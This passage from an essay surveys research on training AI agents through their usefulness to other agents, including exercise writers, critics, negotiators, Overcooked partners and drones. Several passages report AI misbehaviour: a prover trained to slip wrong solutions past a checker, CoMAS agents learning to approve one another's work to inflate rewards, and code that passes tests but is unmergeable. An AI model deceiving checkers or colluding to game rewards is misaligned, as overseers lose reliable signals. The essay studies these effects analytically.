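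Cetin and colleagues also tested the reward itself. They ranked 16 explanations of each problem by reward and trained one student on each rank. The correlation between the ranking and the students' results was above 0.89. The teacher had never trained on the number puzzle Countdown, but students who learned from its Countdown explanations did better than a model trained on the puzzle with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, when the two parts of the reward were badly balanced, some teachers became repetitive or wrote far too much.

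### Exercises judged by the student's progress

A stricter test of a teacher is whether the student learns to do something it couldn't do before. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) built the SOAR system around this test in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They started with competition problems that a model with 3 billion parameters had failed 128 times out of 128. They made two copies of the model, a teacher that writes exercises with answers and a student that practises on them.

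The teacher writes several batches of 64 exercises. A student trains on each batch for ten short steps and then attempts 64 of the real, hard problems. The batch earns the difference between this student's accuracy and the accuracy of a student that skipped the exercises:

$$R(X)=\text{Acc}(\text{student after }X)-\text{Acc}(\text{student before})$$

The program averages the gain over several students, since a single result is mostly luck, and then returns the student to its earlier state. When the average gain over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the student keeps what it learned from the best batch and becomes the new baseline. The teacher never receives the hard problems, only a measure of how much its exercises helped.

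After training on hard problems alone, new students solved 9.6% of an unseen set of equally hard problems from the MATH collection in at least one of 32 attempts. Adding the best exercises to their training raised this to about 19%. Using four times as much computing power without the exercises added only 2.8 percentage points. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, the exercises added 4.2 percentage points. They also helped on Olympiad problems that had not been used to select them.

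The student still failed most of the time. On the MATH problems, its first-attempt success rate rose from 0.5% to roughly 2%. But the exercises gave about three-quarters of the benefit of MATH's official training set of 6,750 problems, and about half on HARP. The teacher itself got no better at the hard problems, so a model can apparently learn to write useful exercises for problems it can't solve.

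Sundaram and colleagues also trained three teachers on a difficulty reward like that of Absolute Zero. The exercises from one of them produced little or no progress on any test set. Under the difficulty reward, a set of 128 questions contained an estimated total of about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for progress and 35 for the untrained model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, found that 63% of the best exercises made mathematical sense but only a third had a fully correct solution. The researchers conclude that the structure of an exercise matters more to a struggling student than its answer. That may be true of this student, but people would not want a textbook made of these exercises. The reward did not penalize errors as long as the student improved.

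Measuring the student's progress also takes a lot of computation and gives a coarse reward. With 64 test problems, one more correct answer adds 1.6 percentage points, and on very hard problems most batches may add none. *GASP* (2026), which describes another method of writing coding tasks, notes that such rewards can be sparse or noisy and require repeated training of the student. In *CompassPlay*'s (2026) reconstruction of SOAR, each update of the teacher required 16 student training runs, and 20 updates took 109 hours of GPU time. All 64 exercises in a batch also receive the same reward, so a useless exercise can get credit for progress that others produced. A true difference reward would require retraining the student without each exercise in turn, which would take far more computation. *CompassPlay* instead scores each exercise separately.

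### Critics

A critic can be rewarded for the quality of the corrected answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic comments on a program, the model that wrote the program revises it, and tests show whether the revision works. Sounding severe or well informed therefore earns the critic little if the revised program still fails. The critic trained with one code-writing model and one round of comments, but its comments also helped other models and remained useful over several rounds. Revisions based on untrained critics' comments introduced new errors more often. The relative gains were largest on difficult problems.

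Essays can't be checked with tests the way programs can. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter reward for feedback on such writing. A comment earns credit only if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model follows it, and the revision improves in the respect that the comment addressed. A good revision alone is weak evidence that the comment helped, because the model might have improved the text without it or for some other reason. Correct advice can also be too difficult for the model to carry out, so the critic and the writing model train in alternation to keep the advice suited to the model's current ability.

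This approach assigns credit carefully, but something still has to judge whether a weakness is real and whether the text has improved. Without a test to run, people or another model must make that judgement, and model judges have biases.

### Convincing a weaker checker

A receiver that is less capable than the helper could instead be used to train the helper to write in a way that a weaker reader can check. This would help people, who increasingly have to check work by systems that are better than they are at the task. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers.

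A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the checker, judged whether they were right. The prover earned a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that the checker accepted. The checker then trained on both kinds, using the known answers, and the cycle began again. A checker trained only on helpful solutions might have accepted anything that looked tidy. The sneaky prover kept supplying mistakes that the checker would otherwise have missed.

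Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the checker became harder to fool. The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had little time to read each one. As training went on, these readers judged the helpful solutions more accurately. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check. But that model became more accurate than the helpful prover, so making solutions easier to check meant giving up some accuracy.

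This is the best evidence that usefulness to a program can turn into usefulness to people, because people judged the result. But the readers became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, while the small checker became better at it. The checker had practised on thousands of such solutions with the correct answers available, and the readers hadn't. So usefulness to the checker matched usefulness to people only for the honest solutions. School mathematics is also easy for people to follow, and the result may not carry over to a proof that takes an expert a month to read.

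### Rewards from discussion

CoMAS has no answer key in its training loop. Instead, a solver and a critic split one point according to a third agent's score. This split keeps the agents' average reward near 0.5 whether or not they learn anything. The average stayed there throughout training, which Xue and colleagues present as a sign of stability, but evidence of learning has to come from the outside benchmarks.

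The largest gain was on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where agents working together in AutoGen improved from 52.6% to 72.4%. A single untrained agent working alone scored 84.0%, so training recovered part of the accuracy that the agents had lost by working as a group. The gain is still useful to anyone who needs agents to work in groups, and two rival training methods made the same agents worse at GSM8K in that setting. For a single agent, the gain was 1.4 points.

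Using more agents improved the results. In two of the four set-ups, average scores fell slightly when one agent played all the roles, but rose by about two points with four agents. Pairing a Qwen model with a Llama model also worked better than using two copies of Qwen, probably because the two models make different mistakes.

### Many games instead of one

Schaul hopes that having agents play many language games will produce a much wider range of useful behaviour in closed loops. He defines a language game as a set of rules, written in code, for an exchange between one or more agents, and a score for each player at the end. Debates, negotiations and role-plays all fit this definition, as do the lessons and critiques described above. He takes the term from Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher who argued that words get their meaning from the many activities in which people use them.

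A single score that captures everything people want from language is very hard to write, but a score for one narrow game is often easy. Schaul therefore wants a system to play many narrow games, with what he calls a meta-critic choosing among them. The meta-critic only has to judge whether a game has done the agent more good than harm, not whether each sentence is good, and it can wait until the agent has played for a while. He thinks bad behaviour may be easier to notice afterwards than to prevent by design.

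SOAR works a little like this on a small scale. Each batch of exercises resembles a game that a student tries out, and the hard problems act as the meta-critic by showing whether the game was worth playing. They can do this because people supplied their answers. Nobody has a comparable test for most of what people want, so the problem of aligned feedback shifts from judging answers to judging games. It may be easier there, because a judge of games makes fewer and coarser decisions.

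Schaul goes further and imagines agents that write new games for themselves. He acknowledges that the larger game of inventing good games has no well-defined score. He says it is an open question whether a substitute such as learning progress would keep the games varied and aligned.

### Whether models have a culture

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told Dwarkesh Patel that nobody had yet put into practice two powerful ideas about groups of models. One was culture, a growing body of knowledge that models keep for their own purposes. "Why can't an LLM write a book for the other LLMs?" he asked. The other was self-play, in which one model would set increasingly difficult problems for another. He suggested that the models were still too childlike for either.

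Taken literally, Karpathy's remark about self-play was already out of date, since Absolute Zero had appeared that spring. His more cautious claim, that he had seen nothing that convincingly achieved it, was easier to defend. In April 2026, Bailey and colleagues still wrote that existing self-play methods for language models don't sustain learning over long periods. Their own guided loop ran for millions of attempts, and SOAR got a student past problems on which direct training had stalled. So 2026 brought self-play in Karpathy's sense, with gains for language models that are real but don't yet match those of AlphaZero's loop in Go.

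Culture has changed less since the interview. Sakana AI's teachers were already writing lessons for other models before then, and the lessons helped students much larger than the teacher that wrote them. But a culture accumulates because readers add to what they have read and pass it on. SOAR never collected more than 256 successful exercises, its student advanced at most four times, and it has no step in which a later teacher reads the collection and improves it. None of these experiments tests whether people would want to read anything in a library that models had written for one another over many generations.

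### A chain and a ring

A small model, invented here for illustration and not taken from any of these works, shows what such a library would need. Let $v_i$ be the value that a system credits to agent $i$, and $r_i$ the reward that agent $i$ earns directly from outside the group, for example from people or from an answer key that people supplied. The number $W_{ij}$ says what share of agent $j$'s value goes to agent $i$ because $j$ used $i$'s output, and $g$, which is below 1, shrinks the credit each time it passes from one agent to another. Then

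$$v=r+gWv$$

Substituting the right-hand side into itself again and again gives

$$v=r+gWr+g^2W^2r+g^3W^3r+\dots$$

as long as no agent hands out more than its whole value in shares. Every term contains $r$, so all value in the model starts as outside reward and travels back along the links of use.

Suppose agent A writes lessons, B learns from them to criticise programs, and C uses B's criticism to write programs that people want. C earns an outside reward of 1. With $g=0.9$, the values are 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A, even though nobody outside sees A's lessons. An agent ten steps from the outside reward would have a value of 0.35.

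Now let the three agents write reports only for one another, so that B uses A's reports, C uses B's and A uses C's. No one outside reads any of them, and $r$ is zero throughout. Following the credit around the ring gives

$$v_A=0.9\,v_B=0.81\,v_C=0.729\,v_A$$

which is true only if $v_A=0$, and then the others are worthless too. If the system began with a mistaken estimate of 10 for each agent, the estimates would fall to about 7.3 after one trip around the ring and 0.4 after ten.

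At $g=1$, nothing makes the values fall. The equations then require only that the three values be equal, so 0, 10 and a million are all solutions. The agents could all keep excellent ratings forever, whether or not the reports were any good.

In a ring with one outside customer, the agents' values can exceed the reward that comes from outside. If A earns an outside reward of 1 and the agents still use one another's reports, the values are 3.69 for A, 3.32 for C and 2.99 for B, because credit goes round the ring, returns to A and is counted again. Giving each agent a difference reward for the outside result itself avoids this inflation, because removing an agent can't reduce that result by more than the whole reward of 1.

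Most of the experiments with language models are short chains, as the table shows.

| Helper | Receiver during training | Source of outside reward | Receivers that took no part in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining teacher (Cetin and colleagues) | A student with 7 billion parameters | Known solutions | Students with 32 billion parameters |
| Exercise writer (Sundaram and colleagues) | A copy of the same model | Answers to the hard problems | Newly started students |
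| Code critic (*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*) | One code-writing model | Tests of the revised program | Other code-writing models |
| Prover (Kirchner and colleagues) | A smaller checker | Known answers | People short of time |

These loops can be closed, since people can store all the answers and tests before training begins. CoMAS is closer to the ring, but it avoids the ring's zero because its scores draw on what the model already knew from human text, which acts as a weak outside reward. That weakness may be why the gains for single agents are small.

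Scoring an agent by its usefulness to other agents therefore ties its score to outside value when the chain of use leads to a reward the agents can't set themselves, and when each receiver's score measures a real improvement. If either condition fails, the agents may only be passing credit to one another. The scoring also works the same way whatever is rewarded. If people had rewarded C for clicks instead of working programs, A would receive 0.81 for lessons that led to clicks.

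### Collusion and shared blind spots

In the small model the links of use are fixed, but real agents can learn to approve of one another's work. Xue and colleagues saw this when they removed the separate marking step from CoMAS, so that critics gave verdicts on solutions directly and earned rewards for agreeing with one another. The average reward rose from about 0.8 towards its maximum of 1.0, because the agents had learned to support every solution. No agent had to plan this, since training reinforces whatever raises both sides' rewards. When the researchers instead removed the critics and let agents mark solutions alone, the marks became harsher and harsher. In both cases the trained agents did worse on the benchmarks than untrained ones.

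The full version of CoMAS prevents mutual approval by making the solver and critic compete for the same point. But competition doesn't help with errors that neither can detect. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of mistakes. If they miss them independently, only 4% get past both. If they are copies of one model and miss the same ones, 20% get past both, and a third copy wouldn't help. Using different base models reduces the overlap, as the mixture of Qwen and Llama suggests, but models that learned from mostly the same web pages will share some mistakes.

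Another remedy is to freeze the receiver, as both Stöpler and colleagues and the code critic's designers did. A listener that never changes can't join its speaker in inventing a private code, but it also can't correct its own weaknesses. Stöpler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which speakers learned to exploit quirks in a frozen listener. Kirchner and colleagues instead kept training the checker, using the sneaky prover to expose its weaknesses. This works only where someone knows the right answers, because without them the checker couldn't tell which prover had been sneaky.

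Testing a helper's output on receivers that played no part in training is an easy way to find out whether it has learned to help or only to score well with its training partner. A trick that depends on one model's quirks will probably fail with a different model, so it is encouraging that the code critic's comments and Sakana AI's explanations helped models they weren't trained with. If all the receivers share a blind spot, though, a trick that exploits it will pass this test too. Catching that requires an outside check, such as running the program or asking a reader with different knowledge.

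## What people make of the results

An agent that helps unfamiliar programs may still be a poor partner for people. Researchers have tested this by having people bargain, cook, play board games and race with agents that learned largely from one another. Others have measured what chess and Go players learned from superhuman programs, or asked people to judge code and research produced by language models. Most of these studies are small.

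### Bargaining with people

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to divide a few books, hats and balls by chatting in English. Each player has a private value for every item, and its values for all the items add up to 10. When the chat ends, each player states who gets what. A player scores the value of the items it receives, but both score 0 if they fail to agree or their statements conflict.

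These agents learned from people as well as from each other. They first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people. One agent then practised on another by reinforcement learning, with its own score as the reward. The reward depended only on the deal they reached, so two agents lost nothing by using phrases that no person would use, as long as both interpreted them the same way. When the researchers let both agents learn, the agents' messages drifted away from human language. Lewis and colleagues mention this in a single sentence, without measurements. To prevent it, they let only one agent learn and made it go back to imitating people after every four updates.

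The frozen partner kept the conversation in English, but it was easier to bargain with than a person. The table compares three agents. The third also simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages and sent the one with the best expected score.

| Agent | Deals with the simulated partner | Deals with people | Agent's average score with people | People's average score |
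|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| The same, with lookahead | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Against the simulated partner, reinforcement learning and lookahead together raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 8.3. Against people, its average went from 4.7 to 4.6, so it gained nothing even on a measure that counted only its own points. The people's average score fell by 1.6 points. Two people bargaining with each other reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points each.

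The strongest agent tended to repeat the same demand in slightly different words. The simulated partner usually gave way, but people often walked away without a deal. The agent also learned to open messages with "deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Messages that opened this way usually came at the end of the human negotiations, so the agent's model predicted that the word would help an offer succeed.

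### Sharing a kitchen

Bargainers want different things, so some friction is to be expected. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which both players want the same thing. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it in a dish, which earns them 20 points each.

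Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much lower with a network that imitated human players. This was partly because the imitator was a weaker player than the agents. But an agent trained with a different imitator did much better with the same partner, so the self-play agents were also coordinating badly.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent and an agent trained in a population of other agents. It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best agent in the other two. The differences were smaller than with the simulated human, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people figured out the agents' habits and worked around them.

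Some of these habits were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they always went the same way round for a given job, and if a person was coming the other way, they kept colliding until the person gave up and moved.

### Conventions that work equally well

Two cooks in the ring-shaped kitchen deliver the same amount of soup whether they both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. They have to settle on one direction during training, and which one may be a matter of chance.

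Suppose a game consists of ten trips, and each trip succeeds only if both players go the same way. A self-play agent that always goes clockwise scores 10 with its copy. It scores 0 with a person who always goes anticlockwise, and averages 5 if half of all people go each way. More self-play won't help, because the agent already has a perfect score with its copy.

The problem grows quickly with the number of choices. If a task involves ten independent choices between two equally good options, the chance that an agent and a person have settled on the same ten is

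$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024}$$

Language depends on thousands of such choices, since any sound could have stood for any thing. Self-play would have almost no chance of finding the set that English speakers share.

Competitive games are safer in this respect. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the unbeatable strategy that self-play aims for guarantees a minimum average result, whatever the opponent does. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it plans for 8 and gets 1, because the plan depended on the person doing their part. Real programs such as KataGo fall short of the unbeatable strategy, but they don't fail just because people play differently.

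Which convention people use is a fact about people, so by the data processing argument, a closed loop cannot discover it unless the system already contains information about it. The designer can store the convention in the system beforehand, or train the agent to work it out after training, from its partner's behaviour during the game. In the example with ten trips, an agent that guesses the first time and then copies its partner's direction would average 9.5.

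### Practice with many kinds of partner

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an Overcooked agent to adapt in this way. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each starting from different random parameters so that they could settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it earned half its eventual reward, and at the end of training. A new agent then practised with all 96 copies. Since these partners never changed, the new agent had to adjust to them.

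The researchers recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with various agents and received ten cents for every dish of soup served. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with each of the other agents, including one trained on a human model. People also preferred the new agent to each of the others, though its lead over the one trained on a human model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

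Practice with unskilled partners was essential. When Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained versions of the partners, the average number of deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. With an untrained partner, it fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Increasing the pool from 4 to 32 self-play agents raised deliveries with the simulated human from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

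Carroll and colleagues took their results as a reason to train with human data, although they allowed that enough variety might recover most of the loss. The later study supports that possibility, but its human model came from only a few recorded games in each kitchen, so a better model might have been a stronger competitor. The result still favors closed loops, because the training used no information about how human players behave.

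*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that creates a varied set of partners by rewarding each new one for working badly with the earlier ones. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent trained on these partners scored higher than 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner. The sample was small and the result only narrowly significant (p = 0.045), but no other agent in the comparison beat the human average.

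This variety among practice partners doesn't cover differences in what people want from the game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wanted to make tomato soup and picked up only tomatoes, in a kitchen that also had onions. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues added onions anyway, and the mixed soups matched no order and earned no points. Its practice partners had all trained to earn as many points as possible, and none had simply preferred tomatoes. The paper proposes adding partners with such preferences, even where these lower the score.

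This means variety only partly settles the question. A designer can generate both directions around a ring without knowing anything about people, because there are only two, but to generate plausible preferences, the designer has to know roughly what people might care about. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

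### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. Nobody can get far alone, so players must form alliances and choose when to betray them. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must show their intentions through moves, such as ordering an army to support a neighbour's army.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the seven-player game, a single DORA did poorly among six programs built from human games, but a single program built from human games did extremely badly among six copies of DORA. DORA had learned a different way of playing from humans rather than simply playing badly, since six copies of a weak agent would not have beaten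 the lone human-style program so heavily.

No people took part in that experiment. They did in the next one, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The researchers first trained a network to imitate human players. They then continued with self-play, but subtracted a penalty from each player's reward for moving away from human behaviour:

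$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected result for player $i$, $\pi_i$ is that player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the others, and $\tau_i$ is the imitation of human play. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this penalty gives each move $a$ a probability proportional to

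$$\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected result of the move.

Suppose people choose one of two possible moves only 10% of the time, but that move is better by 0.1. With $\lambda=1$ the policy chooses it about 11% of the time, with $\lambda=0.1$ about 23%, and with $\lambda=0.01$ almost always. The researchers varied $\lambda$ during training so that the agent learned to predict players who stick to custom as well as those who calculate more. The agent itself then played with a small $\lambda$, choosing strong replies to the humanlike play it predicted.

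The resulting program, Diplodocus, entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and all played anonymously. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. On a rating that also accounted for their opponents' strength, they came first and third.

Without the penalty, agents that started from human play still drifted during self-play away from strategies that worked with people, much as Facebook's negotiators had drifted away from English. Training with the penalty could run as a closed loop because the record of human games had been supplied beforehand and the penalty kept the agents close to it. The tournament measured only results, so we can't learn from it whether people enjoyed having Diplodocus as an ally. The game also allowed no conversation, and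 the researchers think an agent trained from scratch with free communication would almost certainly not arrive at English.

### Racing alongside a champion

A collision between racing drones can destroy both, which is more serious than losing a few bowls of soup to a bad partner in Overcooked. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained drones entirely in a simulator to race in groups of up to four. The simulator included downwash, the disturbed air beneath another drone's propellers.

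In three-quarters of training iterations, the learner raced against earlier versions of itself. In the rest, its opponents came from a fixed pool of 20. Four of these had trained alone, purely for speed, and flew without reacting to opponents. The other 16 were snapshots of four agents that had trained together.

Those four agents show how a convention can form among racing drones. They avoided nearly all collisions when racing one another, because each had settled into its own line around the track. When the researchers raced each agent against copies of itself, the agents completed only about 60% of the race on average. The drones trained alone did far worse, with an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate in races between four copies.

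Drones trained against the mixed opposition completed about 90% of a four-drone race against their own copies, and 56% with eight drones, although they had never trained with more than four. On average, 23% of them crashed in races with one to eight identical drones, compared with 78% of those trained alone. In a separate set of simulated races against varied opponents, the safer drones were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower. The drones trained alone still took first place most often, so a team that cared only about winning might choose them despite the crashes.

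Geles and colleagues then tested the drones on a real track against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average before crashing. In four races against three drones, the drones completed 92% on average and he completed 58%. One drone touched Schaepper's drone in the one-on-one races, and none did in the four-way races.

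This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training against varied opponents made racing safer for people. The researchers never raced Schaepper against a drone trained any other way, so the large reduction in crashes was measured only in simulation. He also finished every lap when flying by himself. The drones avoided him well, but he had a harder time racing them than flying alone. He explained that falling behind at the start pushes a pilot into riskier flying, and that a tight pack of drones made it hard to plan overtaking.

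The comparison was also uneven. The drones received everyone's position and speed from 42 cameras around the hall, whereas Schaepper saw only the video from his own drone. Safety came from penalties in the reward as well as from competition. The researchers penalised crashing and flying within 20 centimetres of another drone. They could make the drones more cautious by increasing one of these penalties, though this also slowed them somewhat.

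### Chess and Go players as students

To learn from a chess program, people have to understand why its moves are good. They don't have to share a convention with it, because the rules of chess already define winning. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns every position into a long list of numbers. The researchers took positions in which the program's search strongly favoured one line of play over another. They looked for a small set of weights that gave the favoured line a higher weighted sum of these numbers than the other line. They treated each set of weights as a candidate concept, meaning a pattern the program uses to choose its moves.

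Many candidate concepts were either useless or already familiar. To remove the familiar ones, the researchers checked whether each concept was typical of AlphaZero's games but not of human games. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version then found the right moves in new positions. This test resembles the usefulness rewards that other researchers have used for training, but these researchers used it only to choose which concepts to show people.

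Four top grandmasters then each tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The positions often called for plans, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage, that break the usual principles of chess.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it can't show whether any improvement came from the concepts, from ordinary practice, or from learning to expect strange moves in a test of this kind. Answers were also scored as correct only if they matched the move AlphaZero would play. The study is still a rare direct test of whether people can learn something new from a closed loop, because AlphaZero had never trained on human games.

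Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for similar learning on a much larger scale in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. They collected more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. A superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move led to a 52% chance and the player's to 49%, for example, the player had given up three percentage points.

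After superhuman programs appeared in 2016, players' decisions became significantly better by this measure. Players also departed from earlier games more often, and the quality of their new moves improved. If they had only been memorising a few fashionable openings, we would expect less novelty, at least once those openings had spread.

This study used a Go program to judge play, so players who copied programs would have scored well even where the programs were wrong. The timing also doesn't rule out other causes, such as better training for young professionals. Still, the programs are the most likely explanation, since professionals used them heavily to prepare. AlphaGo, the first famous one, learned partly from human games, but many of the programs that players later studied at home learned by self-play.

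### Work that passes the tests

Most people now encounter reinforcement learning through language models that write code, reports and research. These models learned from human text and usually from human ratings, so they were not trained in a purely closed loop. Studies of their work address the narrower but still relevant question of to what extent work that gets high automatic scores is also work that people want.

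METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with reviewers' judgements in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2025, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but reviewers found that the projects could not accept any of the code as it stood. Common faults were missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. METR estimated that a programmer would need 20 to 30 minutes to bring a passing solution up to standard, about a third of the time the whole task would take from scratch.

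By that estimate the model's work still saves time, so a test score of 38% had some value. But anyone who read it as the share of jobs the model could finish alone would have been badly wrong.

The follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), used newer models. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, and counts a fault as fixed if the repaired program passes a set of tests. METR showed 296 AI-written fixes to four programmers who maintain projects in the benchmark and decide which fixes to accept. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

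Reviewers can be inconsistent or too strict, so METR also showed them human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only about two-thirds of these, and the figure of one half already allows for this. It may still understate what the models can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after a poor review, as a human programmer can. The gap mainly reflects the limits of the tests, which check whether the program behaves correctly, while maintainers also have to work with the code for years.

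Research is harder to score than code, and the little evidence available suggests a wider gap. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents carried out all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had done the original work judged the results and rejected both. Another recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was run on one of the questions, with a similar result.

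Two cases are too few for a general estimate, and scientists may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. But these scientists were also the people best placed to notice a weak experiment. Some mathematicians reacted similarly to OpenAI's manuscripts. An agent can run every experiment without error and still not find out what the researcher wanted to know.

Markets provide a different kind of evidence, because users choose for themselves. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI tools changed software production, and MIT Sloan reported their findings in *AI Boosts Worker Productivity — but Does That Translate to Final Outputs?* (2026). Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

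Taken at face value, these figures mean that activity grew to 2.8 times its earlier level while releases grew to 1.3 times theirs, so the average release involved more than twice as much activity. If total downloads had stayed the same, the average release would have had 23% fewer downloads. A company that rewarded its programmers or agents for activity would have recorded a large improvement, but its customers would hardly have noticed any change.

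Some of the extra activity may have gone into improvements that don't need a new release, and people may take time to discover new software. They also have limited time to try it, so even many good new programs might not raise downloads much. Downloads also don't measure some kinds of value. A program that an office writes for its own accounts may save its staff hours every week without anyone outside the office downloading it.
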